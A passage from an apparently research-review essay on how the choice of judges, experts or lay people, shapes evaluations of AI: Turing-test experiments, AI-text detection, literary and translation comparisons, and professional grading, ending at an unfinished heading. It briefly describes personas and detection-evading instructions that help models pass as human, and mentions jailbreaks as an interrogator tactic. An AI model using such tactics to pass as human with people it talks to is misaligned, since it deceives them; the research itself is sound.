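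Some researchers treat Turing's prediction as a pass mark, requiring a machine to win at least 30% of its rounds. Others, including Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) in *Who are you?*, consider it a forecast rather than a criterion. If it were a pass mark, the result would depend heavily on who the judges were. Both models without a persona would fail with undergraduates but pass with Prolific workers, and ELIZA would come within three percentage points of passing with the latter.

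### Why the students did better

Inattention among Prolific workers could explain part of the difference, since guessing pulls win rates towards 50% and the four weakest systems were all closer to 50% in that group. But guessing can't have moved LLaMa with a persona from 45% to 65%, or GPT-4.5 with a persona from 69% to 76%, because both rates ended up further from 50%. Either the persona appealed more to Prolific workers or the real people it competed against seemed less human.

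Undergraduates questioned fellow undergraduates and Prolific workers questioned other Prolific workers, so the people the machine was compared with changed along with the judges. If students write in a livelier way than people doing paid online tasks, a machine would lose to students more often even if the same judges questioned both groups.

Jones and Bergen also changed the prompts between experiments. They told the models in the student experiment that they were in San Diego and gave them the current psychology courses. In the Prolific experiment, they gave the models details of the payment and a US city chosen partly by how much traffic it sent to their website. In both versions, the persona was an introverted young person who liked internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona because it worked best on visitors to that website, who were a third pool of judges.

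Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground, the background that an interrogator shares with the human witness. A student can ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus, and a fellow student can answer. Prolific workers have less in common beyond the platform. Kabbach argues more generally that a Turing test gives a meaningful result only if the interrogator and the human witness have roughly the same idea of what is normal. Otherwise the interrogator may mistake an unfamiliar person for a machine.

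A machine can try to avoid such questions. Turing allowed it to use tricks, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* notes that these could include pretending to be a foreigner who knows little of the local culture. This excuse works better when the interrogator questions one witness at a time, because in a three-party test between students, a witness who doesn't know the campus is compared with one who does.

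Common ground is a plausible explanation for the students' advantage, but the evidence for it is indirect. The students were also better at spotting ELIZA, which doesn't require campus knowledge, so some of their advantage was probably more general. Whatever they had in common, they still judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of rounds. Jones and Bergen published the transcripts, so other researchers could check whether students who asked about campus life were right more often than those who didn't.

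A cleaner experiment would have students and Prolific workers each question witnesses from both pools. A cheaper one would keep the witnesses and prompts constant by showing the same finished conversations to readers from both pools. If one pool's readers were right more often, the pools would differ in how they read a conversation, not only in what they ask.

### Longer and stricter tests

Jones and Bergen later extended the test from five minutes to 15 and ran it with 205 new Prolific workers. According to Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of its rounds, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

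LLaMa's 56% matches its overall result in the five-minute experiments, but that result included the students. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Longer conversations therefore seem to have helped interrogators somewhat, though the two groups of workers were recruited separately and may have differed in other ways. Comparing GPT-5's result with GPT-4.5's can't show the effect of time, because the model also changed.

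Jones and Bergen cite two other three-party tests in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. One of them, reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin and colleagues, 2025), aimed to follow Turing's instructions more strictly. Both tests used older models, so the high detection rates can't be attributed to the procedure or the judges alone. The San Diego students identified GPT-4o without a persona, also an older model, 83% of the time, and the Prolific workers identified it 75% of the time.

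### Whether knowing about AI helps

In the public test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2023, interrogators who said they knew more about language models were better at spotting them. But in the 2025 experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy among Prolific workers or students. The number of games an interrogator had completed was related to accuracy among Prolific workers but not among students. Jones and Bergen conclude that accuracy is fairly uniform across the population, even among people who do research on language models.

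The later experiments were too small to support that conclusion firmly. A study of 126 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25, and a study of 158 people has the same chance of detecting one of about 0.22. For the 2023 test, which had 1,979 participants, the figure is about 0.06. The later experiments also measured each person's accuracy from at most four verdicts, each about a different kind of AI witness. Such a rough measure makes any real correlation look weaker. A modest benefit from knowing about AI would fit both sets of results.

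Knowledge may also help only when interrogators use it. In the 2025 experiments, interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, but few did either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Interrogators chose their own strategies, so those who tried jailbreaks may have been better judges anyway. An experiment that assigned strategies at random would test whether the strategies themselves improve accuracy. Jones and Bergen suggest studying whether people can learn the effective ones.

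Knowledge of AI can also go out of date. An interrogator who learned in 2023 that chatbots write formally would be easily fooled by a persona that leaves out apostrophes and full stops. Tests in which people read text but can't ask questions show more clearly what frequent users of AI can detect.

### Judges from the group being imitated

The sociologist Harry Collins and colleagues have used imitation games for two decades to study people rather than machines. A judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden respondents, one a fellow member and one an outsider pretending to be a member. If the judge can't tell them apart, the outsider has learned to talk like a member. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, explain that the result depends on both the outsider's fluency and the judge's knowledge of which questions separate members from everybody else.

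These games require judges who belong to the group being imitated, because membership gives them the expertise to assess the answers. In Finland, for example, second-generation Finnish Somalis found it difficult to imitate majority Finns, even though they had grown up in the country. A judge who was not a majority Finn might have noticed nothing wrong with their answers.

Researchers have since put language models in the outsider's place. In a 2025 test by Segersven and Arminen among rock climbers, the model was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts but could not talk convincingly about bodily experiences such as fear, or about the discipline of training. A judge who had never climbed would probably have been satisfied with the slang.

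Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish judges to do well too, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In May 2026 they recruited participants from a Finnish university's database, and 36 completed the test. Each participant chose their own questions and saw two answers to each, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

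The researchers asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as a human, rather than writing a persona themselves. This makes the results depend less on the researchers' skill at writing prompts, which differs between studies. They added only a length limit to keep the model's answers about as long as the human ones, which removes length as a cue.

Imitation-game researchers report an identification ratio, the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of verdicts. Verdicts in which the judge has no confidence count as undecided. A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and 0 is the result expected from chance. The Finnish judges' final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03.

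The model therefore passed by the preregistered standard, which required that the judges' ratio not differ significantly from chance. With 36 judges, this standard is easy to meet. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, or an accuracy of 35% to 68% if undecided verdicts count as half right. The study also didn't include a weak chatbot like ELIZA to check that the judges could recognize even an obvious machine.

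The judges' explanations are more informative than the overall score. After each question they said which answer they thought was human and why, and the researchers sorted the 178 explanations by the kind of evidence used:

| Evidence the judge relied on | Number of verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal experience, taste or feeling | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang or grammar | 58 | −0.35 |
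| Known features or limits of AI models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong far more often than right. The worst cue was colloquial Finnish. Judges explicitly took it as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. That split is much too lopsided for guessing. The judges had noticed a real difference between the answers but misread it, because the more colloquial answer usually came from the model. The model had written itself instructions that included using everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

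Language had been the most reliable cue in imitation games between people, because outsiders did not talk like members of the group. Finnish judges who relied on language were using a rule that works on people, but they lacked an accurate idea of what a 2026 model can do. This was despite 83% of those who registered for the study using language models. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a judge needs both an insider's knowledge of the group and realistic expectations of AI.

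Verdicts based on features of AI models had the highest ratio, which fits this conclusion. But there were only 24 of them, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The categories are also somewhat subjective. The two researchers initially disagreed on 39% of the verdicts (kappa = 0.46) and settled those by discussion.

### Judges who know the person

A machine can also imitate one particular person, and then the natural expert judges are that person's friends. In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats with a target and an impersonator and must decide which is the target. In a first study with ten groups of three acquaintances, all players were human, and interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds.

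The researchers then built an impersonator of the lead author from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. They gave it a personality profile, a short autobiography and access to an archive of more than 400,000 messages he had sent or received. Twenty friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years, acted as judges or rival impersonators. When the AI competed with one of his friends to seem like him, judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author, they chose the author in 13 of 20.

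Neither result is distinguishable from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. If friends really pick the right person 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than chance.

The rules also took away much of a friend's advantage. Participants had to discuss an invented emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could be disqualified for asking unrelated personal questions. Without that rule, a friend could have ended the game with one question about a birthday present. The researchers also didn't tell participants that an AI was playing, so the interrogators judged whether a message sounded like their friend, not whether it came from a machine. Only 6 of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

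Some friends noticed that the AI overdid his style. They mentioned too many emojis, the same greeting three times, and a favourite phrase he normally saved for the end of a conversation. A stranger could not have known that any of this was unusual for him.

Wellyanto and colleagues, whose own study didn't include strangers as judges, describe a related experiment that did. In the Individual Turing Test, judges ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a particular person. The AI methods failed when the judges knew the person and did far better when the judges were strangers. This is clearer evidence that results depend on who is judging than the San Diego comparison, where the witnesses and prompts changed along with the judges.

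Familiarity doesn't always help the judge, however. In the all-human study, interrogators were wrong every time only in the group whose members felt closest to one another, and right every time only in the next two closest groups. Close friends are better at recognising each other but also at impersonating each other. Each group played only three rounds, though, so this pattern could be coincidence.

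### Choosing judges by their record

Profession, membership and friendship are indirect signs that someone will be a good judge. A more direct approach is to give candidates a qualifying test and keep those who can reliably identify machines. Fooling those judges would be a much harder test for a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that a machine's success is much stronger evidence of intelligence when it comes in many long games with skilled participants.

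A test to qualify interrogators needs more rounds than they usually play. If all the San Diego students had been equally skilled, about one in ten would still have been right in all four of their rounds by luck, even after accounting for how hard each machine was to identify. If candidates must be right in at least 14 of 20 rounds, a judge who is right 75% of the time has a 79% chance of qualifying, and someone who guesses has a 6% chance. At five minutes a round, 20 rounds take each candidate an hour and forty minutes.

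If good judges are rare, one qualifying test isn't enough. Among 100 candidates of whom 5 are skilled and 95 guess, about 4 skilled judges and 5 or 6 lucky guessers would qualify. A second qualifying test would remove most of the guessers. The final result has to come from new rounds, because luck inflates the scores that got people selected.

Asking people to rate their own accuracy would be quicker but doesn't seem reliable. In the 2025 experiments, students' estimates of their accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy, but Prolific workers' estimates did not.

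None of the live tests by Jones and Bergen, Segersven and Henttonen, or Wellyanto and colleagues selected interrogators in this way. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. That would select judges by profession, and experts might do no better at this task than students. Judging published transcripts would be an inexpensive first qualifying test, but it would only identify people who read conversations well, and finding people who ask good questions requires live rounds.

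## Expert and lay judges of writing, translation and professional work

Judges who see only a finished piece of work can't question whoever produced it, so their verdicts depend on how well they read it. A judge can be good at recognising AI text without being good at judging quality, and vice versa.

### Who can recognise AI text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

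In one study, five readers first tried to tell which of 60 articles were written by AI. The four who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, made almost no mistakes. The researchers then hired four more people with similar experience, who did about as well.

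On average, the five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Those rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 3.2, compared with 0.1 for the other four readers. Yet the other four were almost as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

The non-experts treated any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, although the reverse is true. They flagged many human articles as AI-written because they took neutral prose as a sign of AI.

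The frequent users judged 300 articles in all, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Individually they were less reliable. One of them caught 5 of 30 articles by o1-Pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none of the 30 it wrote under instructions meant to evade detection. This reader took informal writing as a sign of a human author, much as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language. The other four each caught at least 87% of the articles in both batches, so the majority was still right about nearly all of them. Another frequent user had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT uses often. In the batch with Claude's articles, this reader missed 20% of them and mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI.

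Five people are a small sample for a general claim. The researchers noticed the first frequent user because of a high score, but they chose the other four for their experience, so those four are better evidence that the experience matters. Even so, four successes out of four are compatible with as few as 40% of frequent users having the skill.

Other recent studies also show how much the choice of readers can matter. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) sought the upper limit of human detection, and their 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) found an accuracy of about 59% among 214 participants. The texts also differed, so the choice of readers may not explain the whole gap.

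Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help people tell AI text from human text. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes one test in which eight spine surgery specialists read applicants' personal statements and another in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists read mental-health advice. Neither group could reliably tell which texts were AI-written. In a third test, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d' of about 0.5. Eight specialists are too few to rule out a modest skill, but the lecturers did much worse than the frequent AI users.

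Short lessons don't help much either. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), paid online workers tried to tell whether stories, news and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3, a leading model of the day. They were right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three brief lessons before the task. Accuracy was 52% after written advice, 53% after paired examples, and 55% after three practice texts with feedback, the only statistically reliable improvement. Workers given the practice texts commented twice as often on what a text said and less often on its spelling and style. The frequent users in the later study recognised AI text that was much more fluent, so they probably learned things from long exposure that three examples couldn't teach.

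### Detection and newer models

Russell and colleagues tested models from 2024. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 43.0% of AI-altered posts overall, and 48.9% of those altered by the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The non-experts who judged articles recognised more of the AI text (57%), but they also wrongly flagged about half of the human articles, while the LinkedIn readers flagged only about 22% of the human posts. Leaving out "don't know" answers, the LinkedIn readers' d' was about 0.7. They had some skill but tended to answer "human", even though an AI had altered three-quarters of the posts.

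An altered post is also harder to recognise than an article written entirely by an AI, because some of the person's own material remains. Software also detects such mixed texts less reliably. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI models to judge who had written a text. In one sample, Claude Fable 5.2 detected 96.5% of the entirely AI-written texts, but 81.2% of those in which an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas.

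In a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one human text out of 9,687. AI judges also did nearly as well on stories written after their training. Recent AI writing can therefore still be identified from the text alone. People who use the newest models every day may be able to identify it too, but five readers' results on text from 2024 models don't establish that.

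For some purposes, wrongly accusing a human writer is a worse mistake than missing AI text. Desai and colleagues recount that in May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that published the story, asked Claude whether the accusation was true. Readers who flag half of all human writing as AI could not have helped settle that dispute, no matter how many AI texts they caught.

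### Trained writers and general readers

In the first stage of the literary comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the models had only instructions and a few examples of each author's writing. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on the authors' complete works. The same two pools of judges then compared its excerpts with the human ones.

| AI system | Question | AI win rate with trained readers | AI win rate with general readers |
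|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

The researchers report the fine-tuned win rates directly. The prompted win rates are calculated from the odds ratios, whose square roots are the ordinary odds of choosing the AI. The fine-tuned results confirm this calculation. For style among trained readers, the odds ratio was 8.16. Its square root gives odds of 2.86 to 1, which match the 74% win rate that the researchers report.

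After fine-tuning, both pools of judges preferred the machine, though one did so more often than the other. The gap between their quality judgments shrank from 30 points to 12 but remained statistically significant.

The trained readers' change in preference was linked to recognisable AI style. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high Pangram scores, while general readers showed no such aversion. Trained readers may dislike the habits that give AI away, such as clichés. They may also have guessed that an AI wrote the excerpt and judged it more harshly for that reason. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram scores and trained readers' choices, so both explanations remain possible.

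*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the reasons that 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning. A passage can do well by the lay judges' criteria and badly by the trained writers', so the two groups could disagree even if everyone read carefully.

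The trained writers preferred the human prose in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only a prompt, and the AI's prose in 62% after fine-tuning. Those figures are majority verdicts, which exaggerate any preference among individual readers. The other paper counted individual verdicts, of which 73% favoured human prose over the prompted AI's and 58% favoured the fine-tuned AI's over human prose. With panels of three independent readers, those figures would become 82% and 62%. The two papers' results are therefore closer than they first appear.

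When the researchers told 21 of the writers that they had chosen AI prose, some began to question their standards for good writing, and others contrasted how people and machines write. For those writers, quality may depend partly on who wrote the text, which a blind comparison hides. Wang and colleagues also found that people don't always prefer human text, particularly when they can't clearly identify its source.

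The trained judges and the writers they judged had all studied in American creative writing programmes, which could lead the judges to favour the kind of writing those programmes teach. This possible bias doesn't invalidate their verdict as evidence of what impresses literary editors, and several of them have since become editors or won book contracts. It is a bigger problem for claims about good writing in general.

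### The translation dispute

Researchers in machine translation had a similar argument some years earlier. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and their scores for the system didn't differ significantly from those for professional translations.

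Later that year, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed the same translations to professional translators. The translators had no significant preference about which was more accurate when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole documents. Judges who see only one sentence at a time can't notice when a sentence that is well translated on its own clashes with the one before it.

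Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did. They also found that half the Chinese test material had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On material first written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better. The claim that machine translation had matched human translation therefore depended on both the test material and the judges.

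Freitag and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators marked individual errors in the output of leading systems from the 2020 evaluation at WMT, the annual machine translation conference. They ranked the systems very differently from the crowd workers in the original evaluation and clearly preferred human translations. Some automatic measures agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. The professionals also followed a more careful procedure, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from expertise.

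These findings are about systems from 2018 and 2020. Current models translate far better, so the rankings are out of date, but the change in method has lasted. For its 2025 evaluation, WMT used professional annotators and source texts several paragraphs long.

Replacing crowd workers with AI judges wouldn't necessarily bring the results closer to professional ones. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judges on 20 datasets, including translation. On graded scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. In one example, an expert gave an awkward German translation of "Great backpack but overkill on the straps" 59 out of 100, while three AI judges gave it between 90 and 96. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI models may both rely on surface features, but they call this speculative. Experts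 and non-experts also judged largely different datasets, so the experts' material may have been harder.

### Professionals as judges of professional work

*GDPval* matches judges to the work more closely than most evaluations do, with lawyers grading legal work and nurses grading nursing work. Patwardhan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The best model's share has since risen to roughly 74%, and several models have passed 50%.

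At this standard, a professional's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, which costs about $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Each model completed each task three times, and three people graded each version, so each task gave nine comparisons per model. Using more graders per task reduces the effect of any one person's preferences but doesn't add tasks, and the public set has only 220.

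Professional judges still respond to presentation. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its files carefully, above all for formatting errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The judges' response may be reasonable, since an employer would also object to such errors. But a rise in the win rate can come from neater files as well as from better legal or financial reasoning.

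Professionals can also judge how bad a losing piece of work is, which a win rate doesn't show. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were in the catastrophic category, which included giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A lay judge could recognise an insult to a customer but might easily miss a wrong diagnosis in a well-formatted report.

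*GDPval* didn't have lay judges grade the same work, so it can't show how much using professionals as judges affected the results. It is evidence of how people in an occupation rate AI work on well-specified tasks, but not of whether clients or managers outside the occupation would rate it the same way.

### How far experts agree

*GDPval* graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each pair were always better and graders made mistakes independently, this would mean that each grader picked the better piece about 82% of the time. An AI whose work was better on 90% of tasks would then win only about 76% of its comparisons.

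That calculation treats all disagreement as error. Some of it probably reflects different priorities, in which case there may be no true winner. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they rated it better than the human's 23% of the time.

In the literary study, agreement among the trained readers about writing quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 with prompted AI to 0.67 with fine-tuned AI. The fine-tuned AI won only 58% of comparisons, but the readers largely agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better, sometimes the AI's and sometimes the person's. They should have disagreed about most pairs if the excerpts had been equally good. Agreement among general readers stayed low, at 0.12.

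Experts agree much less when the options are similar in quality. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of people outside their pair, so that agreement reached through discussion wouldn't count as independent.

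Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed on 49%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, where it reached 68%. In some discussions the researchers found that they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and in others they found that someone had misread the proposal.

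To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77%. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they had to compare scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

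The 77% therefore describes cases that at least one confident researcher found clear, not how often AI safety researchers agree about proposals in general. Claude Fable 5, the best AI judge tested, matched the labels 60% of the time, so it did worse than people on the clear cases. On the full set of proposals, the researchers agreed so little that an AI judge had hardly any consensus to match.

*InsightPro* (2026) found more agreement about research ideas. Three experts scored 72 ideas across 12 fields, with an average correlation of 0.57 between their scores. If scores follow a bell curve, two such experts would rank a random pair of ideas in the same order about 69% of the time. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.59.

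The choice of items may explain part of the contrast, because judges agree more easily when quality varies widely. The *InsightPro* ideas came from six different systems, while a single system wrote all the *TASTE* proposals. High agreement may therefore mean only that an evaluation included some obviously weak work, and it doesn't guarantee that the same experts can judge between the best AI work and the best human work.

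### Where lay judges are enough

For some tasks, lay judges give much the same judgments as experts at a small fraction of the cost. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) recruited 420 people from Prolific to compare answers to search queries, half written by people and half by GPT-4o. The judges said which answer was easier to follow, which covered more aspects of the topic and which was better overall, among other things. Five people judged each pair, and their combined verdict on one of these points cost about 30 cents. The researchers checked a sample against expert judgments and found no sign that the crowd was systematically failing at the task.

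The researchers accepted only workers with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%, and they rejected anyone who rushed. They also gave more weight to judges who seemed more competent. The result therefore supports using a screened crowd, not an unscreened one.

They also left out factual correctness, because checking it would have required judges to compare each answer closely with its sources. Lay judges who can tell which answer is easier to follow may still prefer a clear answer that contains a false statement. The finding therefore doesn't show that lay judges can pick the better answer when accuracy matters most.

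*Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, a post on Ehud Reiter's blog, describes another task that lay judges handled well, a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which their results were similar to those of experts. The post contrasts this with a 2023 study by Zixiu Wu, Simone Balloccu and colleagues, in which therapists and lay people rated replies to a patient, some from a real therapist and others from AI models. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 for replies by GPT-2, an early and often clumsy model, but 0.44 for replies by the more fluent GPT-3.

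Reiter's explanation is that lay people miss the subtler problems in better text, or that its fluency misleads them. That is plausible, but the correlation could also have fallen simply because most of GPT-3's replies were acceptable. The two groups would then have had smaller differences in quality to agree about, and random variation would have mattered more. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have therapists pick out fluent replies with serious faults and see whether lay judges notice the faults.

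In the same study, expert and lay judges both rated identical replies by real therapists as less coherent when the other replies came from GPT-3 than when they came from GPT-2. The drop was considerably larger among lay judges. Lay judges can therefore rate human work lower partly because the machine's text has changed what they expect.

The two kinds of task differ mostly in whether a judge can see the relevant faults just by reading the text. Anyone who reads English can tell that a search answer is muddled or a forecast is hard to follow. But a judge has to know the source language to notice that a fluent translation has changed the meaning, and has to know therapy to notice that a kind reply is bad therapy. Prose style may have no hidden faults of this kind, and lay readers are the right judges of what they enjoy.

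As AI improves, a task that lay judges could once assess may come to need experts. Early systems made grammatical mistakes and wrote incoherently, and lay judges could notice both. Once those faults disappear, the remaining ones are more likely to require specialist knowledge to detect. Lay judges who agreed with experts about an older model may therefore disagree with them about a newer one. Researchers can check this cheaply by having experts judge a sample of the new model's work, as long as the sample includes fluent answers with errors that only an expert would catch.

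## How pay and motives change the verdict

A judge who knows enough to recognise an error still has to read closely to find it. Many online judges earn a fixed amount per item, so reading slowly lowers their hourly pay. A judge who rushes can see that a text is fluent but is likely to miss a contradiction between two paragraphs, which can help an AI whose prose is smooth but whose content is weak.

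Judges who skim can distort a result more than judges who guess, because guessing only pulls a win rate towards 50%. Suppose an AI's texts win 30% of comparisons when judges read carefully and 60% when they skim. The AI would win 45% of comparisons if half the verdicts came from skimmers, and more than 50% if over two-thirds did.

### Crowd workers and English teachers

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared how English teachers and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the same stories. Reddit users wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, an early language model, wrote another 200 from the same prompts. Judges scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The researchers didn't tell either group that a machine had written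 some of the stories.

Crowd workers earned 20 cents for each story they rated. At that rate, someone who took 70 seconds, the teachers' average for a human-written story, would make about $10 an hour. One worker averaged 22 seconds, or about $33 an hour. Mechanical Turk's timer showed six minutes per story for this worker because it kept running while people had several tasks open. After correcting for this, the researchers found that about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story.

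| Judges | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three groups of workers who rated the human stories on different days. Depending on the day, GPT-2 could look about as good as people on all four measures. Even the teachers rated its grammar the same as human grammar, so a quick look at the sentences would not have revealed what was wrong with the stories.

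Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because crowd workers noticed the difference when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, even though the 35 cents they earned for the pair was less per story than before. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous, and that seeing a human story alongside corrects this. The teachers rated all 400 stories and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, while most crowd workers rated only one or two.

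The teachers' advantage therefore combines skill, practice and effort. The form of pay doesn't explain it, since the teachers received a flat $125 and could also have earned more per hour by rushing. The researchers recruited them through personal networks, which may have made them more conscientious, but three teachers hired through a freelance site gave similar results. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the freelance teachers.

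### Paying for accuracy

If flat pay makes judges careless, a bonus for correct answers should help. The few experiments that test this have found little effect.

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants read 16 online profiles, half of them AI-written, and rated how likely each was to be written by AI. The researchers offered half of those judging dating profiles a bonus for getting at least 75% right, but the bonus made no difference. The target may have been too hard to motivate anyone, because a person guessing between two answers would get at least 12 of 16 right only about 4% of the time.

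*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested whether a bonus made raters more accurate at checking AI output. Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. That difference could easily be chance, although the data don't rule out a real gain of several points. AI-assisted raters did slightly worse with the bonus, which could also be chance.

*ChatBench* (2025), in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot, provides limited evidence that bonuses improve accuracy. In a pilot that added 10 cents per correct answer to a $5 fee, mean accuracy on maths questions was higher than in an earlier pilot in 19 of 27 combinations of dataset, model and answer type. Chance alone would give 13 or 14. However, the researchers ran the pilots one after the other instead of assigning people at random, and participants were solving problems, not judging anyone's work.

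This evidence is thin, and none of it comes from comparing human work with a current model's. It gives no reason to expect a small bonus to turn weak judges into good ones. Bonuses might work better where judges have the skill but don't use it. In an experiment described in *RoFT* (2020), crowd workers tried to find the point where a text switched from human to machine writing. The best 5% averaged 3.34 points out of 5 and the worst 5% averaged 0.35, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to skill, because they paid workers for finishing the task and not for correct answers.

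Researchers who offer bonuses have little to guide them. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 41 of the 88 papers that described their payments mentioned only base pay. Studies that paid a bonus usually set its maximum by rule of thumb. Bonuses are harder to design for questions of taste, because there is no correct answer to reward. Paying judges to agree with other people would encourage them to predict those people's opinions rather than report their own.

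### Judges who hand the task to an AI

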